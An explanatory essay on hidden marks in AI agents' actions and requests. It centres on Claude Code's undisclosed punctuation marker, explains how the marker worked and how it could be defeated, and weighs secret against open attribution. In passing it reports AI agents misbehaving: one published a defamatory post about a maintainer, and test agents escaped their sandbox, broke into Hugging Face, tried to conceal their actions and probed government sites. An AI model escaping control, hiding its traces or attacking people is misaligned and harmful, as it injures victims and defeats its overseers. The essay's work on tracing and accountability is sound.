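# Hidden Identifiers in AI Agents' Actions: Tracing Misuse and Keeping Users' Trust

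## Hidden marks in what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or contacting websites. Its developer can build marks into these actions. A mark is a signal that lets someone later learn where an output, action or request came from. Marks serve attribution, which means linking an action to the model, company or person behind it. Agents now make purchases, send emails and execute code. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that when an agent causes harm, investigators have to find out which system acted and who authorised it. Some marks are easy to see, while others are hidden so that no user would notice them. People disagree about whether developers should hide marks and whether a mark should ever lead back to a person.

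### Where a mark can sit

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug that crashes a program whenever someone uploads an empty file, and to submit the fix. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, but the model runs on Anthropic's servers, so the software sends them a request containing the instruction and some of the code. The model returns text and a next action, such as opening a file, running the tests or looking up a library's documentation online. The software carries out the action and sends back the result, and this repeats until the tests pass. Then the agent records the change as a commit (a saved set of edits with a short message) and opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept it.

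An agent's request to the AI company can carry a mark. According to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, Claude Code puts a short attribution block before the model's standing instructions, containing the software's version and a fingerprint computed from the conversation. In June 2026 a developer found another, undocumented mark in the same instructions. The software could alter the punctuation of a line giving the date, according to *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026). Requests can also carry a stable code for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for firms that build products on its models, recommends but does not require this "safety identifier", which the firm makes by hashing (one-way scrambling) an email address or internal ID.

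A mark can also be hidden in the wording of the model's text. A model usually has several acceptable next words, and a developer can steer the choice so that a statistical pattern builds up. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark of this general kind, which survives copying and pasting and may survive some editing. The watermark applies to Claude Code as well as the chat products. In the bug-fix example, it would appear in text such as the explanation attached to the pull request, if that is long enough. Anthropic warns that very short passages give no reliable signal.

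A mark can also be hidden in an agent's choices. When fixing a bug, for example, an agent can often read either the failing test or the source file first. In *Agent Guide*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) nudged simulated social media users' choices, such as whether to bookmark a post or like it, so that a pattern showed up over many rounds. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) encoded a whole identifying number in an agent's choices. To read the number, a checker needs a secret key and a record of both the choices and the probabilities the agent gave to the alternatives. A maintainer looking at the finished bug fix has no such record, so this kind of mark is mainly useful to someone who already holds the agent's logs.

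Files and commits can carry labels alongside their content. When Claude generates an image file, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a signed label in an open industry format known as C2PA. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code by default adds a line to commits naming the model as co-author and, for sessions run in the cloud or by remote control, a link to the session. Users can switch both off. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes commits that list Copilot, GitHub's agent, as the author and the human who set the task as co-author, with a permanent link to the full session logs.

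Last, the agent requested a documentation page from a website. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, propose that agents sign such requests cryptographically. The request includes a web address, and the site fetches a public key from that address to check the signature. In the example in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a vendor's blog post, OpenAI's web agent signs under the address chatgpt.com, and the signature expires after an hour.

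### Three meanings of "hidden"

A mark is imperceptible if a person would not notice it in normal use, whether or not anyone has announced it. It is undisclosed, and called a secret mark, if nobody has told the people whose work carries it that it exists. A mark may also be readable only with a detection key, the secret value needed to check whether a watermark is present.

A mark can have some of these properties without the others. Printer dots, the tiny yellow dots that many colour printers add to each page, were imperceptible and undisclosed for years, but no secret key protected them, so anyone who magnified a page under blue light and worked out the pattern could read it. A disclosed watermark such as Anthropic's is imperceptible, and only organisations that the company admits to its detector can check for it, but its existence and meaning are public. The punctuation marker in Claude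 Code was also imperceptible and undisclosed but needed no key. Once Thereallo had published the code, anyone who could see the raw request could read the marker. A Content Credential does not show in the picture, but anyone can look for one with a free tool from Anthropic. That makes it an open identifier, a mark that anyone can read, like the co-author line in a commit.

An identifier can be publicly documented for programmers and still be hidden from the people it stands for. OpenAI documents the safety identifier for the firms that send it, but each firm determines whether its users hear of it.

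Restricting who can read a mark can prevent accused people from checking the evidence against them. Anthropic, for example, opens its text detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, civil society groups and some businesses, and plans to widen access. Individual programmers are not on the list, so one accused because of the watermark would have to rely on someone else's reading of it.

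### What the mark says

The information a mark carries is its payload. Payloads form a ladder, from the vaguest to the most specific:

- An AI made this.
- This model made it, as when a commit names Claude Sonnet 5.
- It came through this customer of the AI company, which may be a firm with thousands of users of its own.
- It came from this account.
- It came from this session, meaning one conversation or one run of the agent.

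More specific marks take more room. A payload of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so a single bit is enough for "an AI made this". Anthropic lists 19 models that support its text watermark, and distinguishing them would take 5 bits. ChatGPT had about 800 million users in late 2025. Giving each user a number would take 30 bits, and numbering a thousand sessions per user as well would bring the total to 40. A long report has room for 40 bits, but a one-line bug fix may not.

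Most of the dispute is about how specific a developer's marks should be. Marks that mean "an AI made this" or "this model made it" identify only a product that millions of people share, so they expose nobody in particular but also do little to help catch anyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical break-in to a computer network, where the logs show an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". A user's malice or mistake is a likelier explanation than an order from Anthropic, but the log doesn't identify the user.

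Tracing misuse to a user requires a user-level identifier, a payload that someone can link to a particular user, account or session. But every honest user's work would carry one too, including that of a programmer who contributes under a pseudonym or an employee who has an agent edit a complaint about their employer. An identifier can do harm even if it doesn't contain a name, because anyone who can read it and finds the same account number in two places learns that one account produced both. Hashing an identifier such as an email address protects users only partly, since someone with a list of likely addresses can often hash each one and look for a match.

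Errors also become more serious as the mark carries more specific information. Misreading an "an AI made this" mark mislabels a document, while misreading an account number falsely accuses someone who had no part in the action. On its help page, Anthropic describes a positive result only as a sign that Claude may have generated or processed the content, and does not state whether the watermark carries any information about the user.

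| Mark | Place | Payload | Who can read it | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attribution block | Request to the company | Software version, conversation fingerprint | Anthropic, cloud providers, anyone relaying the request | Yes |
| Claude Code's punctuation marker, as Thereallo found it | Request to the company | Signs of how the request was routed, and a time-zone check | Anyone who sees the request and knows the code | No |
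| OpenAI's safety identifier | Request to the company | End user, as a hashed code | OpenAI; the customer can match it to a person | To customers |
| Anthropic's text watermark | Wording | Claude generated or processed this | Approved organisations | Yes |
| The AgentMark scheme of Huang and colleagues | Choice of actions | A number of the deployer's choosing | Holders of the key and the action records | Up to the deployer |
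| Anthropic's Content Credential | File metadata | Claude processed this file | Anyone | Yes |
| Anthropic's commit lines | Commit message | Model, sometimes a session link | Anyone who can see the commit | Yes |
| GitHub's commit lines | Commit message | Agent, human, session link | Anyone who can see the commit | Yes |
| The signature of Meunier and Major | Request to a website | Address whose key signed the request | The website | Yes |

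### When the company's own records are enough

An AI company does not need a mark to know what happens on its own servers, because its provider logs, which record requests and accounts, can already connect a prompt to the account that sent it. Users can switch off Anthropic's attribution block, but Anthropic cautions that this is not a privacy control, because on a direct connection the company still receives the full request.

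Logs are most useful when investigators already have a suspect. The FBI obtained a suspect's prompts to the chatbot Grok by serving a warrant on its maker, xAI. The FBI knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026). OpenAI's (2025) law enforcement policy requires a request to contain enough information to identify the account "unambiguously".

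Logs can sometimes help identify an unknown person too. Stanford CIS (2025) describes an investigation into dark web sites hosting child sex abuse material, in which an undercover agent chatted with the sites' administrator. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and some of the responses. Investigators then obtained a federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. The quoted prompts, rather than a watermark, gave them something to look for in the records.

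A mark helps when the trace is found outside the provider's systems and doesn't identify an account. Suppose the bug fix contained a back door, and a maintainer discovers it three months later in a commit under a throwaway name, with the co-author line switched off. She does not know whether an agent wrote the code or which AI company to ask. A mark showing that Claude processed the text would narrow the inquiry to one company, whose staff could then search their logs for the offending lines. A session identifier would lead them directly to the right record. How much that improves on searching for the lines depends on whether the code survived unedited and whether the company still has the logs.

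*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing observed harm to the operator behind it as a problem in its own right. It proposes using canaries, distinctive planted content that lets authorised parties and the AI company find the session and the account. The method applies to models that a company hosts. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, there are no provider logs to search, and when requests pass through a reseller, the logs may show only the reseller's account.

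Even an account number that can be read perfectly doesn't identify anyone without the company's list of which number belongs to whom. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) splits attribution into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legally responsible person, and would allow them to be connected only through due process. A mark can supply the first link, but the second usually still depends on somebody's records, and it fails if the user signed up with a stolen identity.

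### Three positions

Some would have developers build in secret identifiers, on the reasoning that a misuser who knows about a mark will get rid of it.

Others want open marking, in which agents carry marks that everyone knows about and that the people dealing with them can check. The principle of "traceable identity" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) fits this approach. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Those who choose open marking must still choose a rung. The Singapore principle extends to the user, while the signature that Meunier and Major propose does not authenticate human users and leaves open who operates the agent.

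Under the remaining position, a mark may show that an AI was involved but must never identify the user, so identifying the user would require a legal demand for the provider's logs.

Values account for part of the disagreement. The rest depends on matters of fact:

- How long does a secret mark stay secret, and does it catch serious offenders or mostly careless people? Printer dots have a track record here, and so do canary traps, in which each recipient of a document gets a slightly different copy so that a leaked one gives its source away.
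- How many bits fit into a short text or a few dozen actions?
- Can a user strip a mark out, or plant one that points to somebody else?
- How often would provider logs, perhaps with a mark that names only the company, have found the person anyway?
- Do users react differently when the company tells them about a mark than when a stranger finds it in the code?

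## The hidden marker in Claude Code, 2026

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code hid a small marker in some of the requests it sent from users' computers. Two developers found the code and published it, and Anthropic confirmed it was real. Outsiders therefore know in detail how the software made the marker, but very little about what Anthropic did with it.

### Discovery and removal

Anthropic added the marker in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared that version with 2.1.90 and found only an ordinary date line in the older one. Anthropic's release notes did not mention the change, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

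Neither discoverer seems to have been looking for a hidden mark. The Reddit user LegitMichel777 was taking the program apart to restore a disabled remote-control feature, according to Cybersecurity News' *Alibaba to Ban Claude Code Over Alleged Embedded Backdoor Risks* (2026). Thereallo was inspecting the software for privacy reasons, believing that a program with access to a developer's files and command line deserves a close look. Both published their findings on 30 June, 89 days after the release.

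Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X the same day. He called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" and wrote that the team had been meaning to remove it for a while and would do so in the next day's release. March is slightly before the release of the first version in which anyone has found the marker, so he may have been counting from when the team began work on it. Anthropic removed the code in the first days of July.

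### How the marker worked

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's server, api.anthropic.com. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting lets users send them somewhere else. Some companies use it to pass all their staff's requests through an internal gateway, and some developers use it to switch between models. People who buy access from an unofficial reseller also use it, because their requests have to go to the reseller's server.

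The marker code ran only if this setting pointed away from Anthropic. On a direct connection it stopped at once and left the request alone. When it did run, it went through four steps:

1. It compared the server's name with a list of 147 domains. A name matched if it was on the list or ended in a listed domain.
2. It searched the name for any of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", most of which refer to Chinese AI companies or their services.
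3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the settings for mainland China.
4. It wrote the results into the punctuation of a sentence that Claude Code includes in the model's instructions, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

The domain list included large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. It also included many services that relay or resell access to AI models, like claude-opus.top and openclaude.me. Under the matching rule, its first entry, "cn", covered every address in China's national domain, including those of universities and small firms.

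The apostrophe in "Today's" carried the results of the two name checks:

| Server's name | Apostrophe | Unicode character |
|---|---|---|
| No match | ' | U+0027 |
| Matches the domain list only | ’ | U+2019 |
| Contains a keyword only | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Matches both | ʹ | U+02B9 |

The date carried the result of the time-zone check. With a Chinese time zone, the hyphens became slashes, as in 2026/06/30.

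Schmalbach ran a copy of the function on several addresses. For api.deepseek.com and a computer on Berlin time, only the apostrophe changed. For deepseek.cn and Shanghai time, the apostrophe changed to its fourth form and the slashes appeared as well. Few people would notice the difference between these apostrophes on a screen, but they are different characters, so a server receiving the request could tell them apart with a simple comparison.

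Anthropic had also disguised the two lists inside the program. A computer stores each character as a number, and the developers had combined each number with 91 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. For example, "cn" becomes "85", and "85" becomes "cn" again. They then encoded the result in base64, a standard way of representing data as plain text. This hid the names from a casual text search, but anyone who read the code could recover the lists because the program also contained the number 91.

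### What three bits reveal about a person

A choice of four apostrophes and two date formats gives 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, or 3 bits. That is far too few to give each user a unique number. The marker could show that a server was on the list of 147 domains, but identifying which entry it matched would have taken 8 bits.

A rare combination can still greatly reduce the number of possible users. If one user in 10,000 had a particular combination, it would reduce a million candidates to about 100. The most common combination, with the normal apostrophe and hyphens, revealed almost nothing. For example, a company gateway in Frankfurt that matched neither list produced the same sentence as a direct connection to Anthropic.

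The time-zone check was only a rough guide to where someone was. It would have missed a programmer in Shanghai whose laptop was set to Singapore time and flagged a visitor to Berlin whose laptop was still on Shanghai time. Schmalbach found no lookup of the user's internet address in this code and no check for a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. A programmer in China who used a VPN but kept the normal Anthropic address would not have triggered the marker.

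The marker's three bits did not identify a user on their own, but anyone holding the whole request could link them to a person or an account. The code that Thereallo published shows Claude Code putting the date line in the same block of context as the user's email address, when it has one. Each request that reaches Anthropic also belongs to an account.

A changed apostrophe would have been most informative about resellers, whose accounts may look like ordinary subscriptions in Anthropic's logs. It would have been a hint that an account was serving other people, but would not have identified them.

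The marker also appeared only in requests to the model's server, not in the code Claude Code wrote, the commits it made or its visits to websites. In the earlier example of a back door hidden in a bug fix, the maintainer would not have found the marker. The case is therefore good evidence about how a secret mark is discovered and how people respond, but it does not show whether such marks help the victims of an agent's misuse.

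### Anthropic's reasons

Shihipar said the marker was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the concern here was rival companies training on Claude's. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Chinese labs get round this restriction by buying access through commercial proxy services.

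The same document describes a distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax based on request metadata and signs in the network infrastructure. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Resellers also sell cheap individual access. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that resellers offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12.

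The code fits the part about resellers well. It ran only when someone changed the server address, as a reseller's customer has to, and its list included many relay services. The code fits distillation less well, because a lab that collected Claude's answers with its own scripts instead of Claude Code would never have produced the marker.

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests another possible trigger, the US government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models. That decision can't be the reason the marker was introduced, because the marker had already been in the software for ten weeks.

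### What the critics objected to

Thereallo thought Anthropic's aim made sense and wrote that the feature was not malicious, but objected to hiding it. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a telemetry field (a labelled item of data about how the software is being used) and explained it in the documentation and release notes. Developers already let coding agents read their files and run commands, so they have to rely on the company's account of what the software does. Thereallo argued that hiding a signal in the instructions "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe".

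Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could instead have blocked routers it did not support, or told users that prompts may contain routing metadata. Such a notice would have disclosed what kind of information the company was collecting without giving resellers the list of domains or the method.

LegitMichel777 was harsher, calling the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust" and describing it as spyware. Schmalbach agreed with the Reddit post about the mechanism but thought the spyware label was too broad and preferred "covert route fingerprinting". That term seems more accurate, since the published code checked a server address and a clock setting and did not collect the user's files. Belanger reports that the episode also upset privacy advocates, and contrasts it with Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude to surveil American users.

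A reseller that relays every request could have deleted a documented field, which is the usual argument for secrecy. The hidden marker was also easy to defeat once someone knew about it. Thereallo says someone could defeat it by changing the server's name, changing the time zone or altering the program, and LegitMichel777 also argued that a skilled attacker would have no trouble. The marker's usefulness depended on resellers not reading the code. Anthropic has released no figures on how many resellers the marker caught before the end of June.

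Thereallo also argued that the feature mostly punished ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. The code only partly supports this. It checked every custom server address, but it left the sentence unchanged if a developer used an internal gateway that matched neither list and a computer outside the Chinese time zones. False alarms were most likely in narrower cases. A researcher comparing models through a server with "deepseek" in its name would have been flagged, as would a team that had named its server "minimax" after the game-playing algorithm. Whether being flagged had any consequences is a separate question.

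### What happened at the receiving end

Schmalbach ran the marking function on a local machine and did not capture live traffic, so this test could not show what reached Anthropic. A request sent to a custom address goes first to whoever runs the server at that address. The operator can read the marker, rewrite the sentence or answer the request without forwarding it. For example, a request to api.deepseek.com goes to a rival lab and may never reach Anthropic. The Decoder's statement that Anthropic could read the marker instantly holds only for requests the operator passed on intact.

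Shihipar's explanation implies that Anthropic's servers checked for the marker, because otherwise it could not have protected against anything. But he did not say how Anthropic used the results. A match might have led to an automatic ban or a closer look by staff, or Anthropic might only have counted matches to learn how common resale was. These uses would have affected users very differently, and the code on the user's computer does not show which was the case.

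Some people in China suspected that the marker was connected to account bans. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a wave of suspensions at the end of June that removed nearly all Claude accounts in the country, including one of the writer's two. The timing suggests a link, but the article does not show that the marker caused any of the suspensions. The marker cannot have identified users who connected directly, and Anthropic had other information about its accounts.

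By 7 July, according to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had acknowledged and removed the code but had not published a detailed review of what happened. The security vendor Penligent lists several details that Anthropic had not documented, including how its servers processed the signal, how long it kept the data and exactly which release removed every related component. Shihipar also wrote that the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" but did not describe them, so users cannot tell whether they include another secret mark.

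They can at least inspect what their own computers send. Malwarebytes advises organisations with sensitive work to review updates before installing them, and to capture complete requests in a test environment and look for odd characters in the instructions. Inspecting the requests would have exposed the punctuation marker, but only if the test used a custom server address that triggered it, since a direct connection did not.

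### Alibaba's ban and the Chinese government's warning

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told its staff on 2 July that it had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks". Its ban on using Claude Code in the office would start on 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company told employees to use its own coding platform, Qoder, instead. Alibaba also had them remove Claude models from company computers, according to *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026).

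Alibaba gave the marker as its reason for the ban, and the hidden list did include the company's own domains. But in June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in what it called the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic. Alibaba staff were also using a product that Anthropic did not offer to Chinese companies. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Alibaba also had a competing product to promote. Because it had several reasons for a ban, its decision is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would have reacted.

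On 8 July a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry issued a public warning about Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Reuters' *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports the platform's claim that the software could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent. The platform advised people to uninstall those versions or upgrade to one without the code.

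The warning correctly stated that users had not agreed to the marker, but describing it as a backdoor risk was an overstatement. A backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system, whereas the published code only sent information out. The time-zone check roughly indicated the user's location. None of the three bits identified a person, although the email address in the same block of context could. The ministry's notice, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *工信部：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患，危害严重*, does not specify which identifiers it refers to.

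Anthropic replied that users in China were not supposed to have Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). That is consistent with its terms of sale, but it does not explain why the company did not tell its permitted customers about the check, which examined any custom server address a user had set, in any country.

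## The case for secret identifiers

Anthropic presumably hid its marker because resellers would have removed one they knew about. The same reasoning applies to hackers, harassers and anyone else who misuses an agent and wants to stay unknown. As a general argument for secret identifiers, it runs:

1. Agents can do serious harm at scale.
2. Victims often do not know who is behind an agent.
3. If a company announces a mark, the people most worth catching will avoid it.
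4. So some marks have to be secret in order to work.

### The argument from evasion

AI agents have already caused harm. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of its system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Huang and colleagues, who designed AgentMark, cite impersonation, automated disinformation and large-scale manipulation as further reasons to make agents traceable.

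The claim about avoidance matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a coding agent in a month, and 50 of them are planning serious crimes. If the company announces that everything the agent writes carries an account number, perhaps 40 of the 50 switch to another model. Nearly all of the other 950 stay because they are careless or have little to lose. Millions of honest users also stay, and their work now carries the number. The company has reduced their privacy as much as a secret number would have, but it catches mostly minor offenders. If it had kept the number secret, the 50 people planning serious crimes would have had no reason to leave.

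Someone who accepts this argument can still want open labels for everyday purposes, plus a secret identifier in case people remove the labels.

The argument leaves out deterrence, though. An announced mark might discourage some of the 50 from going ahead, which a secret mark can't do until people learn about it.

People who misuse agents can also choose an unmarked open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Some of these models are good enough for serious security work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse data from the break-in after commercial models refused to process it.

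Companies that host models keep logs, so a careful criminal may prefer an open-weight model even without knowing of any mark. A secret mark is therefore most useful against people who accept the risk of logs but would avoid a model they knew was marked. Such people do exist, since a harasser might reasonably expect that nobody will work out which company's logs to search.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

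Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

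The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines and connect to commercial or open models. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent. On The Shamblog, he asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they wished, and to prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's location and background but chose not to publish them. In his account, the operator volunteered an explanation, and nobody publicly identified them.

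Tracing the operator would have been hard because the agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine. The Shamblog reports that the operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator later deleted the virtual machine and the server.

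A hidden user-level watermark might have helped trace the post to an account. The post was long enough to carry an account number, and the operator claimed not to have reviewed it before the agent published it, so the wording was probably intact. If a commercial model wrote the post, its provider could have read the number and looked up the account, but an open model would probably not have included a number.

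But the providers could also have searched their logs for sentences from the post, since the whole text was public. Even with a watermark, Shambaugh would still have had to ask several companies, because each would have needed its own key to check for it. The watermark would have helped mainly if a provider had later deleted the conversation but kept its list of account numbers. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account and blog, was another place to ask.

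The mark also probably would not have needed to be secret. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the agent acted alone, the operator did not expect the attack and had little reason to avoid an announced mark. Secrecy would have mattered more if the operator had planned the attack.

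Shambaugh asks for public rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. He concedes that AI companies' safeguards will not help with open models on personal computers.

One clue in the case worked like a hidden mark, although nobody had planted it. The agent's posts used plain apostrophes, while the operator's explanation used curly ones. Shambaugh took this as a sign that a person had written the explanation in a word processor. Claude Code's marker relied on the same two characters, among others.

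### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but they did not know which model it used. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing models on hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off. The agents had escaped from the test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

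OpenAI took a while to realise this. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to an account on another company's service, where the agents had been storing files, including login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the attribution a week after the intrusion ended, by comparing its records with Hugging Face's.

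If the agents' web requests had carried a mark naming OpenAI, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on the first day. But Hugging Face would have needed to be able to read the mark, so one that only OpenAI knew about would not have worked. The agents also sent some requests through other services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages, and those services might not have passed the mark on.

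A mark in the agents' choices could have survived in Hugging Face's long log. But OpenAI would have had to check for it, and if it had suspected its own agents, its ordinary records would have been a good place to start. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

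There is still a reasonable case for putting secret marks on test agents like these. According to WCBM's *Citizen Sleuths Expose the Rogue AI Big Tech Hid* (2026), the agents tried to conceal what they had done, so they might have removed a label they knew about. A company that hides a mark from its own test agents isn't hiding it from customers or exposing their identities, so this case doesn't help much in deciding whether companies should secretly mark what their customers do.

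### Agents that nobody has identified

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, provides better evidence that victims often don't know who is responsible. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes agents using a web security service to get around limits on their internet access, with possible traces going back to November 2025. The researchers linked some, but not all, of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

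A week later the team published a second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. One request contained a basic SQL injection, an attempt to run a command on the site's database. It appears to have failed. Transluce informed the department 100 days later, on 25 September.

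The researchers had to work from indirect clues. For example, the data the agents were looking for seemed to match a question in a public Google benchmark. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce found the tactics consistent with earlier activity attributed to OpenAI but did "not confidently attribute these attempts" to the company. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both the model and the operator as unknown for another set of agents that searched historical newspapers.

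These cases weaken the argument that providers' logs are enough to trace misuse. The Washington Post, as quoted by WCBM, reported that AI companies had initially missed some of their agents' misbehaviour. Logs help only if someone searches them, and a website's owner may not know which company to ask.

A mark could have filled that gap, but a secret one would not have helped Transluce's researchers, who were outsiders working from public records. They needed a mark they could read themselves, or at least a company that had announced its mark and would check samples for them.

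### Copying and reselling

In the Claude Code case, Anthropic was trying to protect its own service. The company had set out the problem in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI labs of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges:

| Lab | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
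| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

That comes to roughly 670 exchanges per account. Many of the accounts may therefore not have looked unusual on their own. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A company has a good reason to keep its identifiers secret. If it acts against a reseller's accounts one by one as it finds them, the reseller can learn what gave them away. A secret identifier would let the company find more of the reseller's network before acting.

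The open-weight objection is also much weaker here. A harasser can use almost any capable model, but a lab that wants to train on Claude's answers needs access to Claude, as does a reseller whose customers are paying for Claude.

A stronger objection is that provider logs may already be enough to trace misuse. Anthropic identified the labs without the marker, publishing its accusations more than a month before releasing it. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The marker may still have helped with resellers whose customers used Claude Code.

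The unnamed "stronger mitigations" that replaced the marker may include some of the defences that Anthropic announced in February:

- classifiers that look for patterns typical of distillation, such as repeated requests for Claude's step-by-step reasoning
- tools for spotting coordinated activity across many accounts
- stricter checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts
- sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities
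- changes, then still in development, to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model.

Most of these defences work on the company's own servers or through its sign-up process, so they do not require hidden code on a customer's computer.

### Secret methods and secret practices

Anthropic announced in February that it looks for coordinated accounts, but it didn't tell customers exactly what its classifiers detect. Banks similarly tell customers that they screen payments for fraud without revealing what triggers an alert. In both cases only the method is secret, whereas with the Claude Code marker the practice was secret too.

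People tend to accept public fraud controls, so supporters of secret identifiers have to explain why a public identifier would not be enough. Announcing an identifier can help misusers by prompting them to remove it or switch to another agent.

A secret key can make a mark hard to find even after the company has announced it. Suppose an agent fixing a bug would normally read the failing test first 60% of the time and the source file first 40% of the time. Huang and colleagues designed AgentMark to preserve those proportions. The key and the hidden number affect which choice the agent makes each time, but someone without the key would still see the usual 60–40 split. The method is public, and only the key has to be secret. Someone misusing the agent might still destroy some marks without finding them, for instance by rewriting a text.

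Some marks work only if nobody looks for them. If Anthropic had announced that Claude Code's prompts might contain routing information, resellers would probably have compared a few requests and found the odd apostrophes within days. Keeping the practice secret gives a simple mark like that more time before someone finds it, which in this case was 89 days.

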